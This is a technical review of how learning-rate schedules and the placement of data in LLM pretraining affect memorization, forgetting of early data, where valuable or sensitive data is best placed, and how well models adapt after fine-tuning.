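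One 610-million-parameter model trained at its peak learning rate until 70% of the way through training, then at 1% of that rate. The loss on new batches kept falling after the drop. But the re-evaluation curve, which plots the finished model's loss on each training batch in the order it was seen, reached its lowest point before the drop and then rose, so the model remembered its most recent data less well than somewhat earlier data. Under linear decay to zero, the lowest point came near the end of training, but the curve still rose in the final steps.

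The position of the dip depended mainly on the timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ as a fraction of the run. A longer timescale moved the dip earlier, and it mattered little whether the change came from the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. When this fraction and the number of tokens per parameter were held equal, the curves of a 111-million-parameter model and a 3.3-billion-parameter model had much the same shape.

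The moving average alone exaggerates how well a model remembers early data. Bergsma and colleagues tested a schedule whose rate repeatedly rose and fell back to zero. Wherever the rate was zero, the loss returned to the level of forgotten data, as the formula predicts. But the dips early in training were much shallower than the update weights implied. Their explanation is that the weights that would best fit a particular batch shift during training. An old update can still be present in the model and no longer help with the batch that produced it. They allow for this with a second factor:

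$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{re}(\hat t) = 1 - c(\hat t)^{p}\,\hat t^{\,m}$$

Here $\hat t$ is the fraction of training completed, $c(\hat t)$ is the normalized update weight, $p$ is fixed at 0.5, and $m$ is fitted to data. A larger $m$ discounts early batches more heavily. In the 1,000-step example with linear decay to zero, the update weight peaks at step 684. With illustrative values of $m=1$ and $m=3$, the formula predicts that the best-remembered points are near steps 790 and 880, respectively. After fitting the rule for $m$ on the smallest models, Bergsma and colleagues predicted the curves of models of up to 3.3 billion parameters with a correlation of about 0.98. The formula predicts only the shape of the curve, not the depth of the dip, so it doesn't show how much the model remembers overall.

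Two 3.9-billion-parameter runs used the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, but one started from random weights and the other from a checkpoint already trained on 900 billion tokens. Their update weights were identical, yet their memory curves differed. The resumed model best remembered data from about halfway through the new run, and its loss on the last batches was as high as its loss on data it had forgotten. Predicting what a model remembers therefore requires knowing how far it had already been trained, as well as the schedule.

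In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues had already plotted similar curves for schedules with different final learning rates, using 610-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter. With a constant rate, or with decay to 10% of the peak, the models fitted the last batches especially well, which the paper describes as overfitting to the end of the data. With decay to zero, this effect disappeared and the best-remembered batches came slightly before the end. The weights in the table above may explain the difference, since the last update still has about half the largest weight under decay to 10%. The common claim that a model remembers its latest data best is therefore roughly right for schedules that end well above zero, but wrong for the final steps of a schedule that ends at zero.

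### Planting text at known points

A re-evaluation curve compares different batches within one run. A more direct experiment adds the same text at different points in training and compares the results with a run that never includes it. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) did this with a single batch in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*. They removed the batch from the data, trained a model, then resumed training from various checkpoints, adding the batch back at a chosen step. The loss on that batch dropped sharply as soon as the model trained on it, then climbed back towards its level in the run without the batch. The gap between the two at the end of training was larger when the batch was added later.

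The new optimizer AdEMAMix changed the forgetting curve. AdamW smooths its gradients with a momentum average that, at the usual setting, gives half its weight to about the last six steps. AdEMAMix adds a second average that can spread half its weight over nearly 7,000 steps. With AdEMAMix, the loss on the planted batch fell less abruptly but also rose more slowly, and more of the improvement remained at the end. Bergsma and colleagues found that changing AdamW's momentum setting hardly affected the shape of the re-evaluation curve, even when they switched momentum off. The two findings are compatible because AdamW's momentum covers a tiny part of a run, while the slow average in AdEMAMix covers a substantial part. Still, rules about memory derived from AdamW may not hold for other optimizers.

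The largest controlled test used *Hubble*, a set of open models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built to study memorization. They planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions in ordinary web text. Each item appeared a randomly assigned number of times, from 0 to 256, so the items that never appeared serve as controls. The planted text made up 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens. For six one-billion-parameter models, they restricted the planted text to one half or one quarter of the training run.

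When copies of the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain it. Intermediate checkpoints indicate that the model forgot the text after the copies stopped. When the copies appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of the text than a model that saw the same copies spread over the whole run.

The moving average does not explain this. The Hubble models used a cosine schedule from $4\times10^{-4}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$ over 48,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1. Under AdamW's weight decay, updates from the first quarter of training have a total weight of about 18% in the finished model, and those from the last quarter about 7%, because the learning rate was much lower by then. If these weights measured memory, the model should remember more from the first quarter. The correction for training progress predicts the opposite. Even with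 $m=1$, it predicts a dip about four times as deep in the middle of the last quarter as in the middle of the first. Most of the forgetting in Hubble therefore seems to come from later learning that makes the old updates useless, and relatively little from weight decay shrinking them.

Every Hubble timing run used the same cosine schedule, so text planted late was both followed by less training and seen at a lower learning rate. This makes the effect of the schedule harder to isolate. The results do show that a low rate does not prevent memorization, since the model remembered the late text best despite learning it at a quarter of the peak rate or less.

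### Why Pythia seemed to show no effect of order

Earlier research had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters that had all seen the same data in the same order. They found that a sequence's position in that order did not affect its chance of being memorized. Memorized sequences appeared to follow a Poisson process, scattered through the training order at a steady average rate with no build-up towards the end.

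Lesci and colleagues did find an effect in the same family of models. They followed about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones across 96 checkpoints. The immediate effect of a batch was larger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate. By the end of training, however, the most recent batches were the best remembered, and many earlier ones had left no statistically significant trace. On average, a batch's effect shrank for about 25,000 steps and then levelled off. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate makes the model both store new information and overwrite old information more strongly.

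This explanation fits the data, but the study doesn't test it, since all the models used a cosine schedule. The "end" in this study is step 95,000 of 143,000, when the models had trained on all the data once and were about to start repeating it. The learning rate was still about a third of its peak at that point, assuming the usual cosine decay to 10% of the peak. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a model remembers the last batches of a completed decay.

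The disagreement most likely comes from differences in metrics and statistical methods, as Lesci and colleagues suspect, and results from Hubble give this some support. In the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detectably lower the loss on that passage, but exact reproduction showed no difference until there were 16 copies. A yes-or-no test of reproduction can miss an average shift that a test based on probabilities detects.

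Repetition probably matters as well. Most of the text that Pythia models reproduce word for word occurs many times in their training data. If a software licence appears hundreds of times throughout the run, the position of any one copy is almost useless for predicting whether the model will remember the licence. The effect of order should be clearest for text that appears in only one period of training, the case Hubble tested.

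### Memories that form early

In the most recent study of these models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) conclude that much of the memorization in Pythia forms early. This seems to complicate the earlier findings further. They examined models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 128 sequences for each. The finished model could reproduce half of the sequences, and the other half were controls. Each half was split between sequences with more than five copies in the training data and sequences with five or fewer.

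One study describes three phases of memorization. Up to about step 5,000, the model acquires basic grammar and begins to predict the memorized sequences better than the controls. Between roughly steps 5,000 and 20,000, the mechanisms behind memorization stabilize. After that, training mostly refines and maintains existing memories. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model ranked the correct next token first for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. It took longer to reproduce whole sequences exactly, and about half of them were extractable by the midpoint of training.

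To explain why some memorized text persists, Eichin and colleagues break each change in a sequence's loss into three factors: how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, how far an update moves the weights, and how well the update's direction matches the direction that would improve the prediction. The match ranges from $-1$ to 1. For updates from the sequence itself, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated memorized text, about 0.25 for rare memorized text and about 0.18 for the controls. Weight decay and updates from other data worked against the repeated text throughout most of training, but updates from other data had almost no net effect on the rare text. On this account, repeated text needs its repetitions because other learning keeps erasing it, while a few rare sequences persist because they happen to depend on directions in the weights that other learning doesn't disturb.

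These findings do not contradict Hubble. Eichin and colleagues chose their memorized sequences from those that the finished model could still reproduce, so the study does not measure how many early memories the model lost. They also simulated each sequence's effect by adding it to a batch at each checkpoint, with an approximation of the optimizer's state, rather than tracing when it appeared in training.

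An early start to memorization is also less certain for rare text. The loss on rare memorized sequences fell below that of the controls by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. A sequence with five randomly placed copies has only about a 3% chance of appearing by then, so most of that early gap must have another source. Perhaps these sequences are easier to predict or resemble other text in the data. An early start and steady maintenance are much more plausible for text with many copies.

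Extractability was also somewhat unstable. When Eichin and colleagues repeated an earlier study's test, between 10% and 20% of the sequences that study had listed as memorized failed it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

### Where to put sensitive text

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training, and Lesci and colleagues recommend the same for text that developers want to use without the model memorizing it. The evidence supports this as long as the text does not reappear later. A private biography that appears once in the first quarter of training and again on a copied web page in the last quarter counts as late text. Developers therefore have to remove duplicates before reordering the data.

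It is also less certain that larger models forget text placed early in training. The Hubble runs that tested timing used only one-billion-parameter models. In the main Hubble experiments, 8-billion-parameter models memorized text after fewer copies than one-billion-parameter models did, and Lesci and colleagues found that memories lasted longer in larger Pythia models. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, showed no measurable memorization beyond the immediate effect of training on a text. Nobody has shown that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would forget the first quarter of its data as thoroughly as the one-billion-parameter Hubble model did.

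Data that the model should not remember can go early in the run or in the final steps of a decay to zero, but early placement leaves much more room for error. The model barely learns from the final steps, but there are few of them, and they come just after some of the best-remembered data in the run. If mid-training then raises the learning rate again, they are also no longer the last steps.

Training on more data also reduces memorization. Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less of the same planted text than models trained on 100 billion. Bergsma and colleagues similarly found that the dip in the re-evaluation curve became shallower as the number of tokens per parameter increased. Unlike reordering, adding data doesn't require knowing which documents are sensitive.

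A failed attempt to extract a text is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. One Hubble test used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. When a person's biography had appeared only 16 times in the training data, an attacker who already had most of it could recover the missing details almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse against the same model. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their results as lower bounds on what the models memorized.

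Developers can also try to remove memories afterwards. Eichin and colleagues zeroed the tiny fraction of the one-billion-parameter model's weights that had contributed most to memorization, and the model stopped reproducing the selected sequences. The loss on control text rose by less than 0.1. They have not established how this affects the model's other abilities, so it isn't yet a substitute for keeping the most sensitive text out of the data. Models also forget early text that developers would like them to keep, which is one reason to use re-evaluation curves when deciding where to place valuable data.

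## Placing valuable data in the annealing phase

Most developers save valuable data for the end of pretraining out of habit, when the learning rate is falling. Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *MiniLingua*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages, lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10% of pretraining, and made high-quality text 30% of the data in that stretch.

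Placing valuable data late in a run leaves fewer updates after it that could overwrite what the model learned. But if the learning rate has already fallen, the model also learns less from each example. Suppose valuable data makes up 10% of a run and the learning rate falls linearly to 2% of its peak. The average learning rate on that data is about 7% of the peak if it all comes in the last tenth of the run, compared with 51% if it is spread evenly. Under a constant learning rate, this average is the same wherever the data is placed, so of these two effects, only overwriting depends on placement.

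### The better placement depends on the schedule

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this trade-off in over 250 training runs. The researchers used two models pretrained on web text. One was an ordinary dense model with 630 million parameters, pretrained on 200 billion tokens. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. It had 2.99 billion parameters and was pretrained on 40 billion tokens. The researchers then continued training on a mixture of web text and mathematics, using 21 billion tokens for the dense model and 4 or 10 billion for the mixture-of-experts model. Within each comparison, they fixed the number of mathematics tokens and changed only their timing and the learning rate.

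The share of mathematics data in each batch either jumped from zero to a chosen level and stayed there, or rose linearly from zero. With a lower final share, the same mathematics data has to start earlier and overlap with more web text.

The result is clearest in the mixture-of-experts runs with 4 billion extra tokens, a quarter of them mathematics. The loss on held-out mathematics was 2.16 before the extra training and as follows afterwards:

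| Learning rate during the extra training | Mathematics spread evenly | All mathematics in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.637 | 1.618 |
| Linear decay throughout, to 2% of peak | 1.635 | 1.734 |

Saving the mathematics for the end worked better than spreading it evenly when the learning rate was constant, but much worse when the rate decayed throughout. The schedule hardly mattered when the mathematics was spread evenly, so nearly all of the reversal comes from training on the late data at a low rate. Across three runs of each of six configurations, with different data or a different data order, the losses varied by only a few thousandths, far less than the differences in the table. But these runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show how much the result would vary between separately pretrained models.

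The same reversal appeared in the dense model, at larger mathematics budgets and from two earlier pretraining checkpoints. But spreading the data as widely as possible was not always best under decay. When mathematics was 10% of the dense model's extra training, the loss was 1.611 with it mixed into the second half at a share of 20%, 1.620 with it spread throughout, and 1.679 with all of it at the end. When mathematics was nearly half of the data, the choice of mixture changed the loss by only about 0.007, presumably because the model then trains on a good deal of it at useful learning rates wherever it is placed.

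This helps explain why Kotha and Liang had earlier reported that mixing old web text back into later training improved performance on the new data, even though the web text takes up room in each batch. In the newer experiments, the benefit disappeared under a constant learning rate, so much of it may come from moving the new data to a point where the learning rate is higher, rather than from the web text itself.

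Under a constant learning rate, saving the mathematics for a final stage with no other data lowered the loss on mathematics but raised the loss on web text. A developer who cares about both may prefer to keep some web text in the final stage.

### When decay should begin

The researchers then fixed the data schedule and varied the start of the decay. In all 19 sweeps, the best decay began well after the mathematics data entered, covering the last 10% to 40% of the period between the first mathematics tokens and the end of training. The table below shows the dense model's results. The last three columns all use a pure mathematics stage at the end.

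| Mathematics, share of extra training | Decay throughout, best mixture | Constant rate | Decay from the first mathematics | Decay over the last 40% of the mathematics stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.611 | 1.542 | 1.539 | 1.516 |
| 25% | 1.502 | 1.472 | 1.448 | 1.428 |
| 47.75% | 1.419 | 1.422 | 1.383 | 1.369 |

When the learning rate decays throughout training, choosing the best data mixture achieves only part of the gain from timing the decay better. At the 10% budget, the best run kept the learning rate at its peak for 9,600 of the 10,000 steps, including the first 600 steps of pure mathematics.

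When the mathematics was added gradually, the best decay for the dense model took up 20% of the period instead of 40%, but the period was twice as long, so the number of decay steps was the same. For the mixture-of-experts model, the best decay was half as large a fraction of the period as for the dense model, and this did not change when Python code replaced the mathematics. Starting the decay as soon as the mathematics was added worked poorly for the mixture-of-experts model. When training ended on only mathematics, this early decay gave worse results than no decay.

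The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Some sweeps tested only two decay lengths between the extremes, and neighbouring lengths often gave similar losses. The experiments also don't settle whether abrupt or gradual entry is better, though gradual entry avoided a temporary spike in how unevenly the router spread tokens among the subnetworks, which could matter for stability in larger runs.

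### A quadratic model of the trade-off

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* includes a mathematical model that produces the same reversal. The model divides what the network can learn into features that both kinds of data train, features specific to web text, and features specific to mathematics. For a fixed learning rate schedule, where the mathematics data is placed affects only the features specific to mathematics.

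Take one direction in weight space that matters only for mathematics. Let $\theta$ be the distance from its best value, $\lambda$ the curvature of the loss, and $\gamma(t)$ the share of mathematics in the data at time $t$. Then

$$d\theta = -\eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,\lambda\,\theta\,dt + \eta(t)\sqrt{h\nu}\,dB_t$$

The first term represents learning. Mathematics pulls $\theta$ towards zero, while web text has no effect in this term. The second term is gradient noise, where $\nu$ is the noise variance, $h$ is the time between updates and $dB_t$ is a random increment. This noise disturbs $\theta$ at every step, even when the batch is all web text.

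Now let $R(s)=\int_s^T \eta(t)\gamma(t)\,dt$, the total learning rate applied to mathematics between time $s$ and the end of training at $T$. Solving the equation gives the expected final loss from this direction:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\lambda\,\theta_0^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(0)}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 h\nu\lambda\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds}_{\text{variance}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the distance at the start. The bias is the error that training on mathematics has not yet corrected. The variance is the noise that remains, and mathematics shrinks only the noise that came before it.

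Under a constant rate, $R(0)$ is the same for every placement, so the bias is too. Putting the mathematics last makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every moment, which removes the most noise. Under decay, moving some mathematics earlier raises $R(0)$ and so reduces the bias, but leaves less mathematics to remove the noise added later.

A small example shows the same pattern as the experiments. Let $\lambda$, $\theta_0$ and the peak rate be 1, let $h\nu$ be 0.02, and let mathematics make up 10% of a run of length 10.

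| Learning rate | Mathematics spread evenly | All mathematics at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.111 | 0.084 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.203 | 0.483 |

In this one direction, the loss would be lowest with no decay. With the mathematics last, keeping the rate at its peak until 0.4 time units before the end and then lowering it to zero raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.12. In a direction ten times as steep, the same short decay lowers the loss from 0.005 to 0.002, because only recent noise remains there. A real network has many directions of both kinds, which is why a short decay at the end can work better than either extreme.

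The researchers prove that the abrupt switch to pure mathematics is optimal under a constant learning rate, but not when the rate falls linearly by more than about 37% and the mathematics budget is small enough. For a decay to 2% of the peak, that budget threshold is about 62% of the data. Under a further assumption about how curvature is distributed, the best data schedule for a long run starts with web text alone, moves to a mixture with a rising share of mathematics, and ends with mathematics alone. They prove separately that the best learning rate decay starts after mathematics is introduced, but this proof covers only long runs with a small mathematics budget and noise that fades no faster in the mathematics features than in the shared ones.

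In the model, web text undoes learning from mathematics only by adding noise. In the Hubble experiments, most forgetting seemed to come from later learning that made old updates useless. Because the model leaves out this kind of forgetting, it probably underestimates the risk of placing data early, and the experiments are a better guide to how early the data can be placed.

### Sorting all the data by quality

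Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found a similar conflict when they sorted a whole dataset. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality score. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower validation loss than shuffling. This advantage shrank as they made the decay longer or deeper, and almost vanished when the rate fell close to zero.

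Their average benchmark scores are less tidy.

| Schedule | Shuffled | Sorted by rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting helped slightly under cosine and hurt slightly under WSD, which is not what one would expect from the validation losses. Half-point differences on these tests are weak evidence, though. The validation text was also high-quality and came from the same source as the training data, so a model that finishes training on similar text has an advantage on it.

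Luo and colleagues suggest either stopping the decay at about a third of the peak learning rate or holding the rate constant and averaging the last six checkpoints. Averaging removes noise without shrinking the updates. Combining the two remedies raised the average score by 1.64 points compared with training on shuffled data with ordinary decay. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, describes a variant that follows the normal decay, then resumes from a late checkpoint at a fixed rate and averages six checkpoints from the resumed run.

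A third of the peak is a much higher endpoint than the 2% that worked well for mathematics, but the two results are compatible. In a sorted dataset, the best documents come last, so even a short decay lowers the learning rate while the model trains on them. In the mathematics experiments, the final tokens were no better than those at the start of the mathematics stage, and the model had already seen most of them at the full rate.

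Luo and colleagues tested runs with an ordinary phase followed by a high-quality phase. Sorting the data in both phases and averaging checkpoints gained 1.2 points, but sorting only the high-quality phase gained nothing. Part of the benefit must therefore come from the order of the ordinary data, perhaps because the model has more time to forget the worst of it.

### Changing the batch size instead

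A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, so it reduces noise much as a lower learning rate does. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, use this to study the same problem with the learning rate held fixed in their theory. In a simplified regression model, they approximate the final excess loss as

$$T^{-s} + \eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt$$

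up to constant factors. The first term falls as training time $T$ grows, at a speed set by the difficulty of the task through $s$. The second adds up noise, where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the noise in the data, $b(t)$ is the batch size, and $K$ gives recent noise more weight than old noise. High-quality data here means data with less noise, which is narrower than what developers usually mean by the term.

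With a constant batch size, clean data is best placed last, according to the formula. But if the batch size already grows on the schedule that best suppresses noise, placement makes no difference in theory when noise is the main obstacle. The gain then comes from using smaller batches on clean data. If clean data has a quarter of the noise, its batches can be a quarter of the size, which gives four times as many updates from the same tokens at the same noise level. When the main obstacle is too few updates, clean data should come last, and the batch should stay small until near the end.

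Zhu and colleagues turned this into a mid-training recipe that cuts the batch size when the curated data arrives, holds it there, then raises it. On a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, mid-trained on 108 billion tokens, the recipe scored 51.5 on average, against 49.8 for WSD and 48.5 for cosine. A related test is more informative about the cause. On curated data, cutting the batch size and then raising it scored 49.1, against 47.7 for only raising it, but on ordinary pretraining data it scored lower, 33.2 against 33.8. Larger effective updates seem to help when the data is clean enough.

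A direct comparison on public mathematics and code data also supports a late decay. WSD with a late decay beat WSD with an early decay by about one point on a 600-million-parameter model and two points on the 15-billion-parameter model. The comparison matched tokens but not training time, and the small batches made training 10% to 20% slower.

### Moving a single block of data

Bergsma and colleagues tested placement more directly by training 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and inserting 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture into a different tenth of each run. Under all three schedules, the best tenth was at the lowest point of the re-evaluation curve. When the schedule suddenly dropped the learning rate to 1% of its peak, the best tenth came before the drop.

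They tested the idea again when they resumed training their 3.9-billion-parameter model. The learning rate had already decayed to zero, so they raised it and trained for another 18 billion tokens, including one block of 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. Placing the block halfway through gave a lower mathematics loss than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest of these rates, even the halfway placement left the model worse at mathematics than before the extra training. Raising the rate to train on new data can therefore harm performance more than the data improves it.

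Bergsma and colleagues offer the same explanation for why finishing training on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, helped Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model's final stage used 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it had about three updates, at learning rates falling from $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero, and could hardly have learned anything from them. The larger model may also have had less to gain, so this case is suggestive at best.

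Bergsma and colleagues' results are in some tension with the mathematics experiments. They found that a well-placed block of code-rich data beat even mixing, including under linear decay, whereas even mixing beat a final block of mathematics when the learning rate decayed throughout training. This may be because the code-rich block was already a blend, more than half of it web text, and they measured loss on that same blend. No experiment has yet compared the two set-ups directly.

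Li and colleagues at Bilibili ran the comparison closest to everyday practice. They trained models with cosine and WSD schedules, with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of the run. WSD with curated data scored best, at 38.1. Cosine with curated data scored slightly below cosine without it. If both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak, as in the team's other comparison, the average learning rate over that last 10% was about 55% of the peak under WSD with a linear decay and 11% under cosine. The team suspects that the model needs time to adjust to the new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for that. They started the WSD decay when they added the curated data, so starting the decay later might have produced a better score.

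### What this means for safety data

If a developer includes examples of refusals, or documents about how an AI system should behave, in pretraining, placing them in the last steps of a decay to zero would probably waste much of their effect. The experiments with mathematics and code favour introducing valuable data while the learning rate is still high and starting the decay some time later. These studies did not test safety data, though, and learning to refuse is a narrower change than lowering average loss on mathematics.

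Small amounts of late data can change how a model answers. Li and colleagues ran two versions of the same decay phase, one of which included 7% instruction data (example prompts with answers). That version scored 51 instead of 44 on MMLU and 29 instead of 13 on GSM8k, but 58 instead of 63 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Some of the gain may come from learning the format of test questions. Safety examples often have a similar format, so a good score on a refusal test just after annealing could be partly superficial too.

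These comparisons don't show that the behaviour would last, because they measure loss or benchmark scores at the end of pretraining. Yano and colleagues found that schedules which look better at that point can do worse after supervised fine-tuning. The quadratic model doesn't show whether the behaviour would last either. In that model, later training without the valuable kind of data adds the same amount of noise wherever that data was placed earlier, so the predicted damage is the same in every case. Real fine-tuning can also train directly against a refusal, and the model has no term for that.

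Once post-training begins, safety data from the end of pretraining is no longer the last data the model has seen. The placement that gives the lowest loss before fine-tuning may not be the one whose effects persist most after it. To find out which placement persists most, researchers would have to place the same safety data at several points under several schedules, fine-tune all the models in the same way, and compare their attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

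## Forgetting and adaptability after pretraining with less decay

More pretraining almost always improves a base model, but it can make the same model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). The schedule may be partly responsible, because the learning rate is usually lower near the end of pretraining, when the model has also seen more data.

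### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in a 3-trillion-token pretraining run. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless answers, and chose the learning rate that gave each checkpoint the best result on that task. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed roughly as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. These differences are small, but the scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs, and they fell on several tests together.

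When the team fine-tuned the same checkpoints on images paired with text, scores on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining, but the models lost more of their text abilities. In 7-billion-parameter models, up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did no such harm. Larger models may be more resistant, or 3 trillion tokens may be too few to reveal the problem. The harm appeared in the smaller model at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a 7-billion-parameter model would reach after about 17 trillion tokens. For comparison, Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

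Springer and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the checkpoints came from one run with a decaying schedule, so the later ones had both more pretraining and lower learning rates. To separate the two, they pretrained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate to zero for every model. At any fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. Tuning that rate for each model helped only partly. As pretraining increased, loss on web text after fine-tuning still eventually rose for four of the six datasets, and loss on the new task rose for two.

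Longer pretraining makes small models more fragile even when the final learning rate is the same. But the learning rate decayed fully for all of these models, so the experiment can't show how much of the fragility comes from decay.

Springer and colleagues reproduce the effect in a two-layer linear network that learns to imitate a fixed $d \times d$ matrix. The network picks up the matrix's singular values one at a time, largest first, and learning the $n$th value $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. Now add random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Each value the network has learned gives the noise something more to damage, so the loss after noise changes by about

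$$\underbrace{2d\gamma^2\sigma_n}_{\text{extra damage}} - \underbrace{\sigma_n^2}_{\text{improvement}}$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a singular value of 0.7 improves the loss by 0.49 and adds 0.35 of damage, so the improvement is larger. Learning one of 0.4 improves the loss by 0.16 and adds 0.20 of damage, so the damage is larger. From then on, more training helps the clean network and hurts the noisy one. Larger disturbances make this happen earlier. The team proves a similar result for fine-tuning, provided the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays the harm, but the network learns the new task less well.

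### Fine-tuning models that never decayed

In their main experiments, Yano and colleagues pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters under WSO and six decayed schedules, then fine-tuned them all. The table compares WSO with two of the decayed schedules at each size, including the one that did best after fine-tuning.

| Model | Schedule | Pretraining loss | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average after SFT |
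|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | WSO | 2.431 | 84.0 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| 1B | WSD to 10% | 2.364 | 83.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 54.1 |
| 1B | WSD to zero | 2.360 | 82.3 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 53.1 |
| 8B | WSO | 2.119 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
| 8B | Linear to zero | 1.992 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 53.9 |
| 8B | WSD to zero | 2.005 | 77.3 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 53.6 |

Without decay (WSO), the pretraining loss was 0.07 higher than with the best decayed schedule at 1 billion parameters and 0.13 higher at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, however, WSO scored higher than the best decayed schedule, by 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively.

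Yano and colleagues then added a mid-training stage on curated data, with or without decay, and averaged the models' scores on seven tests after fine-tuning. Keeping the rate constant through both stages again scored highest, by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 8 billion. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens to see whether the advantage would disappear with longer training. WSO still led by 0.7 points, and by 1.4 after a further 500 billion tokens of mid-training.

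These are gains in adaptability. On MMLU, which partly reflects retention, WSO scored slightly lower at both model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, essentially all of WSO's lead came from TruthfulQA.

### How much of the gain is noise

Yano and colleagues report one pretraining run per schedule and no error bars, so the noise has to be estimated another way, such as from the spread among the decayed schedules. At 1 billion parameters, WSD to 10% and WSD to zero differ by 1.0 points after fine-tuning, three times WSO's lead. At 8 billion, the six decayed schedules score between 53.1 and 53.9, so WSO's 55.0 is at least outside their range.

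The scores are also subject to sampling error. The standard AlpacaEval set has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. WSO's lead on that test at 8 billion parameters was 1.3 points. The error in the difference may be somewhat smaller because every model answered the same prompts, but a lead of 0.3 points on the three-test average is not by itself evidence of a real difference.

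WSO's consistency is harder to dismiss, since it came first in all six settings, against six or seven alternatives each time. If the schedules were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of this would be below one in 100,000. The settings share data, code and evaluation methods, so the true chance is higher, and a bias in the evaluation would repeat in every setting. One possible source of bias is AlpacaEval, where the judge compared each model's answers with reference answers from a lightly fine-tuned WSO model. It is unclear whether this favoured any schedule.

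The mid-training results are also less uniform than their averages suggest. At 8 billion parameters, the second-best schedule decayed the learning rate to 10% in pretraining and then held it there through mid-training.

| Test after SFT, 8B with mid-training | WSO in both stages | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| MMLU | 42.9 | 49.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 47.3 |
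| DROP (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 40.2 | 36.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 31.2 | 29.0 |

A developer who cared mostly about following instructions and general knowledge would choose the runner-up.

Some of WSO's advantage probably comes from what the model learned in mid-training. That stage began at the learning rate where pretraining ended, so models whose rate had decayed to 10% of its peak were trained on the curated data, including mathematics, at that rate or lower. Before any fine-tuning, these models scored between 36 and 42 on GSM8K at 8 billion parameters, while the two pretrained without decay scored 53 and 54. This gap reflects valuable data arriving when the learning rate is too low, and is weak evidence of how easily the model adapts afterwards.

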